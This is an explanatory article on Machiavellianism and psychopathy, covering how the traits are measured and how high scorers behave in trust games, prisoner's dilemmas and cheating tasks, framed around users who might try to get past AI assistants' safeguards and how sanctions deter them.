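# Manipulative users as adversaries of AI oversight and safeguards

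## The two traits, how they are measured, and what safeguards do

An AI assistant converses with a user and may also act on the user's behalf, for example by sending messages, running code or moving files. Developers limit what users can get an assistant to do. Some users try to get past those limits by probing, which means trying repeatedly to find out what gets through. Others use social engineering, which means using a false story, a false identity or social pressure to get a person or an assistant to break a rule. Social engineering takes some ease with deception, which varies from person to person.

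Personality psychologists have studied that difference for more than half a century, mostly through two traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Nearly all of their experiments are about how people treat other people. Any claim about AI users based on these experiments is therefore an inference, and it can be no more reliable than the measurements behind it.

### Machiavellianism and psychopathy

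Machiavellianism is a trait combining cynicism about others, willingness to manipulate them and strategic self-interest. The social psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis described it in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). They wrote statements in the spirit of Niccolò Machiavelli and tested whether people who agreed with the statements behaved differently from people who did not. The trait has little to do with Machiavelli's politics beyond the name. According to *Addiction and the Dark Triad of Personality*, Christie and Geis expected high scorers to be free of mental illness because a manipulator has to see a situation accurately.

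Psychopathy is a trait combining callousness, deceitfulness and impulsive rule-breaking. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) adds thrill-seeking and a lack of remorse to the description. Psychologists group psychopathy and Machiavellianism with narcissism, a trait marked by arrogance and a sense of superiority, and call the three the Dark Triad.

"Psychopathy" is also a clinical term. In prisons and forensic hospitals, a trained assessor uses an interview and case records to rate the person on the Psychopathy Checklist. Most of the relevant experiments instead gave students or paid volunteers a questionnaire that places everyone somewhere on a scale. A high score on such a questionnaire is not a diagnosis, and Machiavellianism has never been a clinical diagnosis.

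Many of the people whom questionnaire studies count as high in psychopathy still disagree with the statements, only less firmly than other people do. In *Measuring the dark triad*, Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) pooled American and Canadian samples that had answered the Short Dark Triad, a common questionnaire on which psychopathy scores run from 9 to 45 with a neutral midpoint of 27. In the twelve samples with psychopathy scores, the averages were between 14.3 and 19.5. A person one standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the mean) above average would still have scored below 27 in every sample.

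### The questionnaires

Christie and Geis's scale, the Mach-IV, has 20 statements. Respondents rate their agreement, often from 1 to 7, and researchers reverse the scores on half the statements so that agreeing with everything does not produce a high total. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a review of research on empathy, divides the scale's content into interpersonal tactics, cynical views of human nature and utilitarian morality. One statement, reproduced in *Political Hearts of Darkness*, is that people should hide the real reason for what they do unless revealing it brings some advantage.

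Researchers later developed shorter scales to measure all three traits in a single survey, then longer ones after critics found the older scales too crude.

| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers | An item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach-IV | 20 | Machiavellianism | Flattering important people is sensible |
| Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP-III) | 34 or 62, by version | Psychopathy | I have broken in somewhere to steal or do damage |
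| Short Dark Triad | 27 | Nine items for each of the three traits | Keep facts about people that could later serve against them |
| Dirty Dozen | 12 | Four items for each of the three traits | – |
| Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory | 52 | Agency, antagonism, planfulness | I think through consequences before deciding |
| Triarchic Psychopathy Measure | 58 | Boldness, meanness, disinhibition | Other people's pain does not trouble me |

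All of these measures rely on self-report, and dishonest people may not answer truthfully, though anonymous volunteers have little to gain from making themselves look good.

Researchers who compare "high Machs" with "low Machs" usually divide their own sample into groups, so the cutoff for "high" can vary widely. Mach-IV totals run from 40 to 160 in the standard scoring, and Christie and Geis called a score above 120 high. In *Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game*, Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei (2018) aimed to compare the upper and lower thirds of a student sample, and their high group began just above 103, barely past the neutral point of 100.

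### How to read a correlation

Most findings about these traits are correlations, written *r*, which range from −1 to 1. An *r* of zero means the two measures have no straight-line relationship, and a negative *r* means one tends to go down as the other goes up.

Mahadevan and Jordan give *r* = 0.2 as the average effect size in social and personality psychology. At that correlation, a person one standard deviation above average on the trait will, on average, be a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the behaviour. The two measures share 4% of their variation, which is *r* squared. If both measures follow a bell curve and people are split at the median on each, the share of high-trait people who are also high on the behaviour is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For *r* = 0.2 that is about 56 in 100, compared with 50 if the trait and the behaviour were unrelated.

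Szijjártó and colleagues found an effect of almost exactly this size in an experiment where 116 students played a game for money. At one point, each student could return part of a sum to a partner. The correlation between Mach-IV score and the amount returned was −0.205. Low scorers returned 514 Hungarian forints on average and high scorers 427, a gap of 86 forints, or about 34 cents.

Within each group, the amounts returned typically differed from the average by about 170 forints. In a random pair of one low scorer and one high scorer, the low scorer would have returned more about 64% of the time.

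Small samples also make correlations imprecise. With 116 people, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to nearly 0.4. Mahadevan and Jordan wanted at least 250 participants, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.2 nine times in ten.

### Are they two traits or one?

Scores on Machiavellianism and psychopathy scales usually correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6. Knitter and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.58 from earlier work, compared with 0.34 and 0.38 for the two traits' correlations with narcissism. In their own Short Dark Triad samples, the correlation between Machiavellianism and psychopathy ranged from 0.45 to 0.68. At 0.58, the scales share about a third of their variation (0.58 squared), so they seem to measure two related but separate traits.

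Short questionnaires are noisy, however, and noise lowers correlations. When Knitter and colleagues analysed the Short Dark Triad with a model that separates shared content from measurement error, Machiavellianism and psychopathy shared 85% of their variance. The model fitted the data poorly, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Stronger evidence of overlap comes from the individual items, as six of the nine Machiavellianism items correlated more strongly with the psychopathy items than with the rest of their own scale. Knitter and colleagues attribute the overlap to items about revenge and influencing others. They still advise against merging the scales, because the parts the two traits did not share correlated negatively.

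*Psychopathy and Machiavellianism* (Miller, Hyatt and colleagues, 2016) compared scales for the two traits in samples of 393 online workers and 341 undergraduates. Both kinds of scale had nearly identical links to other measures, including ratings by people who knew the participants. Miller and colleagues also asked 36 experts to describe a typical Machiavellian. People who score high on Machiavellianism scales did not match that description, because they tend to be impulsive. Miller and colleagues concluded that the scales for both traits appear to measure the same thing. The meta-analysis *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017) also questions whether the Dark Triad traits are distinct enough from one another.

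Defenders of the distinction between Machiavellianism and psychopathy mostly accept that the old scales are flawed, and have built new ones. *Reducing the Overlap Between Machiavellianism and Subclinical Psychopathy* (Grosz, Harms and colleagues, 2020) presented two, the M7 and P7. A successor to the Short Dark Triad, with new Machiavellianism items, reduced the shared variance to between 18 and 24%, according to Knitter and colleagues. The Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory adds planning and self-control, so a high total can come partly from harmless qualities. In Mahadevan and Jordan's second study, of 310 Americans, planfulness was associated with friendlier behaviour towards others, and antagonism with less friendly behaviour.

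In *The (in)distinguishability of Machiavellianism and psychopathy*, Walczak, Rogoza and Jones (2026) had 317 people report on their own behaviour for 30 days. Petrova (2026), in *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism often look identical, but daily behavior suggests otherwise*, reports that the two traits overlapped by more than 70% in people's monthly averages, but by only about 16% in day-to-day changes. A more manipulative day also predicted a more impulsive, antisocial day after it, but not the reverse. The participants were mostly young, educated women in Poland. The wording of the items may account for some of the separation, since keeping a low profile and losing control of oneself are plainly different things to report.

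The dispute affects how patient an adversary safeguard designers should expect. A result from the Mach-IV or the Short Dark Triad is best interpreted as applying to callous, manipulative people in general, since it does not establish that they plan ahead.

### Honesty-Humility and the dark core

Some researchers avoid the dispute by measuring what the dark traits share. Some use Honesty-Humility, one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality. People who score high on it are sincere, fair and modest, and its low end overlaps strongly with the dark traits. Others propose a general Dark Factor, a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so.

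These measures are closely related. Schild, Scigala and Zettler, in *Multiple antisocial personalities?*, tested 456 people on an "antisocial personality profile" that another team had derived from about 192 questionnaire items. The profile correlated at −0.72 with Honesty-Humility and at 0.71 with the Dark Factor, so it shares about half its variation with each. Evidence about people low in Honesty-Humility can therefore supplement limited evidence about Machiavellianism or psychopathy, though the labels are not interchangeable.

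Researchers agree less about what the core consists of. Mahadevan and Jordan list four rival candidates: callousness combined with manipulation, antagonism, low Honesty-Humility, and the Dark Factor. Knitter and colleagues warn that a general factor extracted from Dark Triad questionnaires may reflect a few heavily overlapping items more than any common trait.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

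Researchers use three laboratory methods to relate these scores to behavior. In a trust game, an investor may send money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. In a negotiation exercise, people bargain over a deal, often with private information that they could misrepresent. In a cheating task, researchers pay people according to the result they report for something like a coin flip or a die roll, which they can misreport.

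### What safeguards and oversight consist of

A safeguard is anything that limits what a user can get an assistant to do. Developers train the assistant to refuse certain requests. They add classifiers, which are separate models that score messages or whole conversations and can block them. They also limit the actions an assistant can take. For example, an assistant with no access to a payment system cannot make a payment, however convincing the user's story is. Oversight means that people and automated monitors review how an assistant is used and can step in. When they find misuse, the operator can impose a sanction, such as a warning, a limit or a ban.

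Most people high in these traits never attack an AI system, and most misuse requires no special personality, only a motive such as curiosity, money or a grudge. A small correlation between a trait and misuse would fit this pattern. For illustration, if a trait correlated at 0.2 with readiness to misuse an assistant, and the readiest 1% of users acted on it, only about 2% of people in the top tenth on the trait would be misusers. More than three-quarters of all misusers would score below the top tenth.

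## How people high in these traits behave in trust games

A trust game shows how people treat someone who has made themselves vulnerable to them, since the trustee can keep everything the investor sends. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. An operator who gives strangers access to an assistant is somewhat like the investor, but that comparison is an inference, because the players in these experiments were dealing with other people, or imagining that they were.

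### The payoffs, with and without punishment

*On the psychology and economics of antisocial personality* (Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which both players start with 20 Swiss francs, about $21. The investor either keeps everything or sends 10 francs to the trustee. If the investor sends the money, the experimenter triples it, which leaves the investor with 10 francs and the trustee with 50. The trustee can then return any amount, in steps of 5 francs.

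The two players have 40 francs between them if the investor sends nothing and 60 if the investor sends 10. The investor gains only if the trustee returns more than 10 francs. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing, so the players miss out on the extra 20 francs.

Engelmann and colleagues also ran a version in which the investor, after seeing the trustee's decision, can spend some of their remaining money to punish the trustee. The trustee loses 5 francs for every franc the investor spends. If the trustee returns *r* francs and the investor spends *p*, the investor ends with 10 + *r* − *p* and the trustee with 50 − *r* − 5*p*, or with nothing if that is negative.

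| What the players do | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps everything | 20 | 20 |
| Investor sends 10, trustee returns nothing | 10 | 50 |
| Investor sends 10, trustee returns 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Investor sends 10, trustee returns 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Trustee returns nothing, investor spends 4 on punishment | 6 | 30 |
| Trustee returns nothing, investor spends 10 on punishment | 0 | 0 |

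Investors never earn anything by punishing, because the players are anonymous and cannot build a reputation from one round to the next. If everyone cared only about money, no investor would punish and the extra stage would make no difference.

### How the experiment worked

Engelmann and colleagues recruited 182 volunteers and analysed data from 179. Ninety were investors in every round, and 89 were trustees. Each person played six rounds of each version with randomly assigned anonymous partners, and the experimenters paid out one round chosen at random.

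Trustees decided in advance how much they would return if the investor sent 10 francs. Investors also decided in advance how heavily they would punish each possible return, so they were not reacting in anger to an actual betrayal.

The volunteers had filled in personality questionnaires online some days earlier. *The Dark Side of Personality* (Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reduces 37 questionnaire scores to five factors, each made up of scores that tend to rise and fall together. People high on one factor, which the paper calls antisociality, had high Mach-IV scores and low scores on empathy, agreeableness and trustworthiness.

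The battery included no psychopathy questionnaire, and impulsivity formed a separate factor. The results therefore describe the callous, manipulative side of the dark traits better than the impulsive side.

### What antisocial players did

The table compares the statistical models' estimates for people a quarter of the way up the antisociality scale with their estimates for people three-quarters of the way up.

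| | Less antisocial (25th percentile) | More antisocial (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors: chance of sending 10 francs, no punishment | 68% | 57% |
| Investors: return they expected, no punishment | 11.8 francs | 9.3 francs |
| Trustees: amount returned, no punishment | 13.1 francs | 9.1 francs |
| Trustees: amount returned, punishment possible | 15.5 francs | 14.0 francs |
| Investors: amount spent punishing a return of zero | 2.3 francs | 4.7 francs |

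Without punishment, an investor who sent 10 francs to the more antisocial trustee lost 0.9 francs, while one who sent it to the less antisocial trustee gained 3.1 francs.

The possibility of punishment raised the more antisocial trustee's return by 4.9 francs and the less antisocial trustee's by 2.4, which cut the gap between them from 4 francs to 1.5. None of the other four personality factors, including impulsivity, significantly changed how trustees responded to the threat.

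There is weaker evidence that more antisocial investors sent money less often when they could not punish. A difference of that size would appear by chance about 8 or 9 times in 100 (p = 0.085). There is stronger evidence that they responded more to the option to punish. The option raised the share of investors who sent money from 61% to 74% overall, and each standard deviation of antisociality added about 12 percentage points to the increase. When punishment was possible, more antisocial investors sent money slightly more often than the others.

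The experimenters controlled whether punishment was possible, so they could show that this possibility caused the change in behaviour. Because they could not assign personalities, the differences linked to antisociality may be due to something else that they did not measure. Two obvious alternatives, risk attitudes and cognitive ability, did not seem to explain the results.

### Expecting others to be like oneself

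Engelmann and colleagues think antisocial people assume others are much like themselves. The results of the game without punishment, in which investors and trustees were different people, fit this idea. More antisocial investors expected 9.3 francs back, and more antisocial trustees returned 9.1. Less antisocial investors expected 11.8 francs, and less antisocial trustees returned 13.1. The average return was 11.3 francs, so the more antisocial investors were too pessimistic about trustees in general.

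The same assumption could explain why the threat of punishment worked so well on antisocial trustees. Investors who were more antisocial spent 4.7 francs punishing a trustee who returned nothing. That would have cost the trustee almost 24 francs and left about 26, less than the 30 the trustee would have had after an even split. A less antisocial investor would have left the same trustee with almost 39 francs. Keeping everything therefore looks worse than an even split only to trustees who expect harsh punishment, and people who would punish harshly themselves may be the most likely to expect it.

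This explanation has gaps. Engelmann and colleagues asked investors what return they expected, but inferred the trustees' fear of punishment from how investors punished. The investors also stated their expectations after deciding whether to send money, so some may have adjusted them to fit the decision.

The working paper described antisocial people as trying to get as much money as possible. They tended to earn more, by about 2.10 francs without punishment and 1.25 with it. The 2019 article takes a different view, because antisocial investors gave up their own money to punish strangers when they had nothing to gain from it. Antisocial trustees also returned 9 francs on average when they could safely have returned nothing. The threat of a penalty deterred these people, but they were unusually willing to pay to hurt someone who had let them down.

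### Is the antisocial profile anything new?

Schild and colleagues objected that the antisocial profile mostly renames known traits. They pointed out that it correlates strongly with Honesty-Humility and the Dark Factor, and that it takes far more questions to measure than the established traits, which need fewer than 20. Engelmann and colleagues had not tested whether the profile predicted behaviour better than one of its components, such as Machiavellianism. Other researchers had already linked the established traits to behaviour in trust games and to the belief that others are like oneself.

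In *Reply to Schild et al*, Engelmann, De Dreu and colleagues (2020) took the strong correlations as evidence that the profile measures what it should. They argued that some of the older research had relied on deception and hypothetical payments, whereas they had used real money and told participants the truth. They also noted that the profile predicted behaviour after they had controlled for emotional reactivity, sensation seeking, anger and impulsivity. But they accepted that antisocial personality may be a single trait, and that Honesty-Humility may cover all of it.

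The reply does not answer the main objection, which was about the components of the antisocial factor itself. Engelmann and colleagues controlled for the other four factors. To answer the objection, they would have had to compare the profile with the Mach-IV or an agreeableness scale in the same analysis.

The objection also does not undermine the finding about punishment. If Schild and colleagues are right, the people who returned much more under threat of punishment were just people low in Honesty-Humility, and the result should apply to such people in general. Neither side tested this prediction with a punishment game.

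### Studies that disagree

Other trust game studies differ on which role brings out these traits. *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game* (Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith, 2002) found that people with high Machiavellianism scores returned less money than others but did not differ in how much they trusted.

Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003), in *Playing both roles in the trust game*, found the reverse. In their experiment, 130 students at Middlebury College in the United States could each send up to $10, which the experimenters tripled. A student one standard deviation above average on the Mach-IV sent about $1.30 less than an average student, but Machiavellianism did not predict the share that students returned.

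In a trust game experiment, students played both roles, and the experimenter secretly played their partner. Szijjártó and colleagues found that students who scored high in Machiavellianism returned less, but they found no relationship between Machiavellianism and the amount sent (*r* = −0.005). High scorers also finished with slightly more money (*r* = 0.218).

*Take the Money and Run* (Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues, 2016) is the only one of these studies that measured psychopathy. It tested 220 students in Spain. Half were investors, who could either take a safe €10 for each player or let the trustee decide. The trustee could then give both players €20, or take €30 and leave the investor with €5. Of the 110 investors, 52 let the trustee decide. Of those trustees, 33 gave both players €20 and 19 took the €30.

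The trustees who took the €30 scored higher on both parts of the psychopathy questionnaire, which cover callous manipulation and impulsiveness. They also scored higher on a broader factor that Ibáñez and colleagues called disagreeable disinhibition, made up mostly of callous manipulation and low agreeableness. Each one-unit rise in this factor cut the odds of sharing by about 65%. That figure is very rough because the analysis fitted seven predictors to only 52 decisions.

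Psychopathy did not predict whether investors trusted their partner, but investors with high scores showed stronger skin-conductance responses (a sign of emotional arousal) when they had to decide.

| Study | Participants | Trait measure | Sent less? | Returned less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues | Not compared here | Machiavellianism scale | No | Yes |
| Burks and colleagues | 130 students, US | Mach-IV, after playing | Yes | No |
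| Ibáñez and colleagues | 220 students, Spain | Self-report psychopathy scale | No | Yes |
| Szijjártó and colleagues | 116 students, Hungary | Mach-IV, before playing | No | Yes |
| Engelmann and colleagues, no punishment | 179 volunteers, Switzerland | Antisocial profile | Perhaps | Yes |

### What might explain the differences

The way Burks and colleagues assigned roles may have hidden a relationship between personality and how much trustees returned, because a trait cannot predict much when nearly all the players do the same thing. In the standard version of their game, where each student played one role, trustees returned 40% of what they received. The share fell to 25% when students learned only after playing the investor that they would also be trustees. It fell to 14% when they knew from the start that they would play both roles, and almost everyone in that version kept everything.

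The questionnaires may also measure different things. Someone who agrees with the Mach-IV's cynical statements about human nature has a reason not to send money to a stranger. Psychopathy questionnaires put more weight on callousness and impulsiveness, which matter more when someone has received money and decides how much to return. This would explain why psychopathy did not predict trust in the Spanish study, but not why two of the three Machiavellianism studies also found no relationship with trust.

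Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues suggested that high scorers' cynicism might make them send less, while a liking for risk might make them send more. Szijjártó and colleagues checked part of this idea and found no relationship between Machiavellianism and impulsive sensation seeking, which includes a willingness to take risks.

The timing of the questionnaires differed as well. The students at Middlebury filled in the Mach-IV after making their decisions, and those who had just refused to trust a stranger may have been more likely to agree that people are untrustworthy. Middlebury students also sent about $1.70 more when one experimenter led the session and read out the instructions than when the other did, a larger gap than the one associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in Machiavellianism.

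Studies that recruit people who have played such games before may also find weaker relationships between personality and behavior. McAuliffe et al. (2018) combined 276 people's decisions in trust games and dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide some money. The combined score was moderately related to how altruistic and trustworthy the players were, as rated by themselves and their acquaintances. When 200 of the players returned for a second session, their new decisions no longer significantly predicted these ratings.

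The stakes were low, and nearly all the players were students. A trustee could end a round with at most 50 francs (about $52) in Zurich and €30 in Spain, so these experiments cannot show how the same people would behave with a month's salary at stake.

### Psychopathy in the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers have studied psychopathy more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players decide at the same time. Suppose each has 10 francs and can give it to the other or keep it, and the experimenter doubles any money given. If both give their money (cooperate), each ends with 20 francs. If both keep it (defect), each ends with 10. A player who defects while the other cooperates ends with 30 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

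The results are mixed. *Bargaining with the devil* (Berg, Lilienfeld and Waldman, 2013) reports that a 2008 study by Mokros and colleagues found more defection among people high in psychopathy, while a 1976 study by Widom found no difference. Mokros and colleagues compared criminal psychopaths with healthy participants, two groups that differ much more than students with higher and lower questionnaire scores.

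Widom did find that participants differed in how well they predicted their partners' next moves. Callous participants with little anxiety did about as well as the control group. More impulsive participants did worse, particularly at foreseeing that a partner would defect after they themselves had defected. If that holds more widely, impulsive people may respond less to the threat of punishment than the antisocial trustees in Zurich did, but this is an inference from an old study of a different game.

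Later studies separated the parts of psychopathy and found that only some of them predicted selfish behaviour. In *The psychopath's dilemma*, Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011) tested students in games played only once. Students who scored high on the Machiavellian Egocentricity subscale cooperated less. When players moved in turn, these students were less likely to start cooperating or to return a partner's cooperation.

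Berg and colleagues had 210 students play four money games with hypothetical partners, including the prisoner's dilemma. Coldheartedness and self-centred impulsivity predicted selfish choices. Fearless dominance, which covers boldness, charm and resistance to anxiety, was largely unrelated to the students' choices. A charming, fearless person is therefore not necessarily exploitative, even with a high total score on a psychopathy questionnaire.

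Defection also depends on the partner. In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013) let participants talk to one another before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that they had not been told about. People who scored high on callousness and manipulation were more likely to defect when their partner had shown them little respect by often interrupting them, or when the conversation had given no sign that the two would meet again.

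### Pooled effect sizes

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it is less affected by the quirks of any one. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six money games. These were the trust game, the dictator game, three social dilemmas including the prisoner's dilemma, and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

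The table gives the average correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour, and the number of samples in brackets. Thielmann and colleagues corrected the correlations for measurement error, which makes them slightly larger than the raw values.

| Game and role | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, investor | −0.16 (10) | 0.00 (3) | 0.11 (12) |
| Trust game, trustee | −0.20 (11) | −0.12 (3) | 0.22 (7) |
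| Social dilemmas | −0.16 (20) | −0.13 (17) | 0.18 (27) |
| Dictator game | −0.20 (16) | −0.19 (15) | 0.26 (43) |
| Ultimatum game, making the offer | −0.04 (6) | −0.05 (8) | 0.09 (16) |
| All games | −0.16 (43) | −0.16 (31) | 0.20 (80) |

A correlation of −0.16 is small. It means that about 55 in 100 people from the more Machiavellian half of the population would be in the less cooperative half. The two figures for psychopathy in the trust game, one for each role, each come from three samples, and neither differs reliably from zero. The evidence that people high in psychopathy abuse trust comes more from the other games.

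In the pooled figures, people who score high in Machiavellianism send less and return less on average, which suggests that both sides in the earlier disagreement were partly right. A study with 110 people in each role would detect a true correlation of −0.16 about 39 times in 100 and one of −0.20 about 55 times in 100. If the two tests were independent, about half of such studies would find one relationship and miss the other. Conflicting results like those of Burks and Gunnthorsdottir are therefore unsurprising, even if Machiavellianism works the same way everywhere.

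The link between Machiavellianism and behavior in trust games probably varies somewhat across settings. Thielmann and colleagues estimated that about half the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. They expected the true correlation in a new study to fall between −0.34 and 0.01.

Whether the money was real explains some of this variation. For most traits, it made no difference whether researchers paid the players or asked them to imagine the money, but the three Dark Triad traits had stronger correlations in hypothetical games. For Machiavellianism, the difference was 0.14, nearly as large as the overall average. One possible reason is that a hypothetical game resembles another questionnaire, in which people who describe themselves as ruthless can keep doing so with no money at stake. Studies with real payments are a better guide to what such people do, and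 the effect in those studies is smaller.

Repeated play did not clearly change how most of the traits related to defection. In one version of the analysis, though, psychopathy predicted defection more strongly when the same players met several times. The conversation study suggests that people high in psychopathy may cooperate with partners they expect to meet again, but repeating a game in the laboratory does not seem to be enough to make them do so.

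In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the other person can retaliate by rejecting the offer. The correlation between Machiavellianism and generosity was −0.20 in the dictator game and −0.04 in the ultimatum game. For psychopathy it went from −0.19 to −0.05, and for Honesty-Humility from 0.26 to 0.09. Different people played the two games, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment in Zurich, where the same people played with and without punishment. But the pattern is the same across dozens of samples. Manipulative people treated others much as anyone else would when those others could punish selfishness.

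## When they cheat and what deters them

Trust games show how people treat a partner who will learn what they did. In cheating tasks, people can earn money by lying when nobody seems to be checking. By inference, a user who tells an assistant a false story is in a position similar to that of someone in a cheating task.

### How a cheating task detects a lie

In the private version, participants roll a die or flip a coin where nobody else can see the result, and then report it. Suppose that reporting a four pays €5 and reporting anything else pays nothing. The experimenters cannot tell whether a particular person lied, but they know that only about a sixth of the participants should have rolled a four. If 40% report a four, some of them are lying.

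The share of liars follows from the share of reported wins. Call the honest chance of winning *p*, and the share of people who would claim a win whatever they rolled *d*. Then:

share reporting a win = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

This rearranges to *d* = (share reporting a win − *p*) / (1 − *p*). In the example, *d* is (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.833, or 28%. About a sixth of those people rolled a four and had no need to lie, so about 23% of all participants lied.

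Privacy makes lying safe, but it also weakens any measured link between lying and personality, because a liar and a lucky honest person give the same answer. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, point out that this made earlier estimates of personality effects too small, and they correct for it with a statistical model that contains the formula above.

Other tasks identify individual liars. Researchers can rig a virtual coin so that the first flip always loses, or pay people for every puzzle they claim to have solved when some are unsolvable. These tasks produce cleaner data, but participants may guess that a computer is recording what they do.

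### How common lying is

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) pooled 44,050 decisions from four kinds of cheating task. Their abstract reports 565 experiments, but their dataset contains 558. They included only anonymous experiments with real payments in which nobody could punish a lie. They estimated how many people lied using only the experiments with suitable data.

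| Task | What a liar does | Experiments | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Sends another participant a false message about which option pays better | 165 | 51% |
| Coin flip | Reports the winning side after seeing the losing one | 163 | 30% |
| Die roll | Reports a number that pays more | 129 | 52% |
| Matrix task | Claims to have solved more number puzzles than they did | 101 | 48% |

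Many people who lied did not lie as much as they could have. Reports exceeded the honest average by 30% of the largest possible exaggeration in die-roll tasks and by 17% in matrix tasks. Gerlach and colleagues think people avoid claims that look implausible. Rolling a six is plausible, but a perfect score on a matrix task is less so, because in 91% of those tasks no participant solved every puzzle.

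People also seem to lie less when someone could trace the lie to them. Across the die-roll and matrix tasks, the share of liars was about 36 percentage points lower where the experimenters could see each person's true result. Part of that gap may come from how Gerlach and colleagues estimated lying in private die rolls. They used only reports of the worst-paying number. If a sixth of the participants should report that number and only half as many do, the estimate is that half of all participants lied. But people who roll the worst number have the most to gain from lying, so the true share is probably lower.

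*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, objects to averaging these experiments at all. In one of them, only about 4 of 60 participants should have seen the worst outcome by chance. Nobody reported it, so the meta-analysis recorded that 100% of the participants had lied. The coin-flip average also depends heavily on one paper, whose researchers offered people in 16 countries a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right colour. They used three conditions in each country, and the meta-analysis counted these as 48 experiments. Counting them as one experiment would raise the average from 30% to 35%.

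Joe and colleagues argue that such an average reflects whatever experiments researchers happened to run. In one die-roll experiment, 12 Franciscan nuns apparently told no selfish lies, and a few more die-roll studies on nuns would change the comparison between tasks. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledged errors in how they had coded or selected three results, and corrected the share of liars to 30% for coin flips and 50% for die rolls. They also agreed that the averages describe only the experiments done so far.

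The averages are therefore a poor guide to how many people would lie in a new setting. But even the lowest, 30%, matters for safeguards. If 30 of every 100 people lie when they gain from it and nobody can punish them, at least 20 of those 30 liars must fall outside the top tenth on any personality trait, because the top tenth contains only 10 people.

It is less clear how much the size of the reward matters. Gerlach and colleagues list it among the circumstances that affect lying, but Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which the share of liars stayed about the same when the stakes rose substantially.

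### Five studies of the Dark Triad

*Duplicity Among the Dark Triad* (Jones and Paulhus, 2017) studied these traits in workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. In the first study, 292 people called heads or tails and flipped a virtual coin for a bonus. The instructions said that a glitch allowed more than one flip, and asked people to flip only once to be fair. The program made the first two flips lose and the third one win, so people could win only by breaking the rule.

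Only 13% of participants cheated. All three dark traits correlated with cheating at about 0.2. When Jones and Paulhus analyzed the traits together, none significantly predicted cheating on its own, because the traits overlap and their correlations with cheating were so similar.

The second study added a threat for about half of its 441 participants, who read that the researchers would make random checks and reject the work of anyone who had flipped more than once. The rest received the same instructions as before. A rejection damages a worker's reputation on the site and can make it harder to find more work. The cheating rate was 17% without the warning and 10% with it, a difference that would appear by chance about 2 times in 100.

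The fourth study looked at a more deliberate lie. Jones and Paulhus thought that people who flip a coin again can tell themselves the first flip was bad luck, whereas a false report is harder to excuse. They had 254 people choose one of three doors in each of five rounds, with 5 cents at stake each time. The program made everyone win the fourth round and lose the rest. Participants then reported their number of wins on a separate page, supposedly because the researchers could not link the game to their accounts. Twenty-one people (8%) claimed more than one win, most of them just one extra. A few may have miscounted.

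The table gives the correlation between each trait and cheating in the four studies with money at stake.

| Study | People | Cheated | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: coin flip, no warning | 292 | 13% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2: coin flip, no warning | About 220 | 17% | 0.21 | 0.17 | Not significant |
| 2: coin flip, warning | About 220 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
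| 3: coin flip after watching a video | 501 | About 21% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 4: false record of wins | 254 | 8% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The fifth study involved no payment for lying. Its 262 participants reported how familiar they were with various terms, some of which were made up. Narcissism was the main predictor of claiming to know the made-up terms.

Such correlations can vary a lot between samples. Narcissism was about as strong a predictor as the other two traits in the first study, but not in the second study's group that received the same instructions.

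### Does the threat work on some people and not others?

Jones and Paulhus concluded that Machiavellian people weigh the risk and hold back, while people high in psychopathy cheat anyway. Jones and Jones (2026) use this idea in *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty* to explain why different traits might lead to different kinds of cheating at university. If the idea is right, the threat of a sanction would deter people who plan ahead but not impulsive people.

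There is only thin evidence that the warning deterred people high in Machiavellianism but not those high in psychopathy. The test of whether it weakened the link between Machiavellianism and cheating gave p = 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A direct comparison of Machiavellianism and psychopathy in the group that received the warning gave p = 0.08. When Jones and Paulhus analysed the three traits together in that group, psychopathy did not significantly predict cheating either (p = 0.069).

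These results depend on about 22 people who cheated despite the warning. In a group of 220, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.28. A measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.08 to 0.18, which overlaps most of the first range.

The correlation shows that people high in psychopathy cheated more than other people who had read the warning, but not how much they would have cheated without it. Even a much firmer result would therefore not show that threats have no effect on them.

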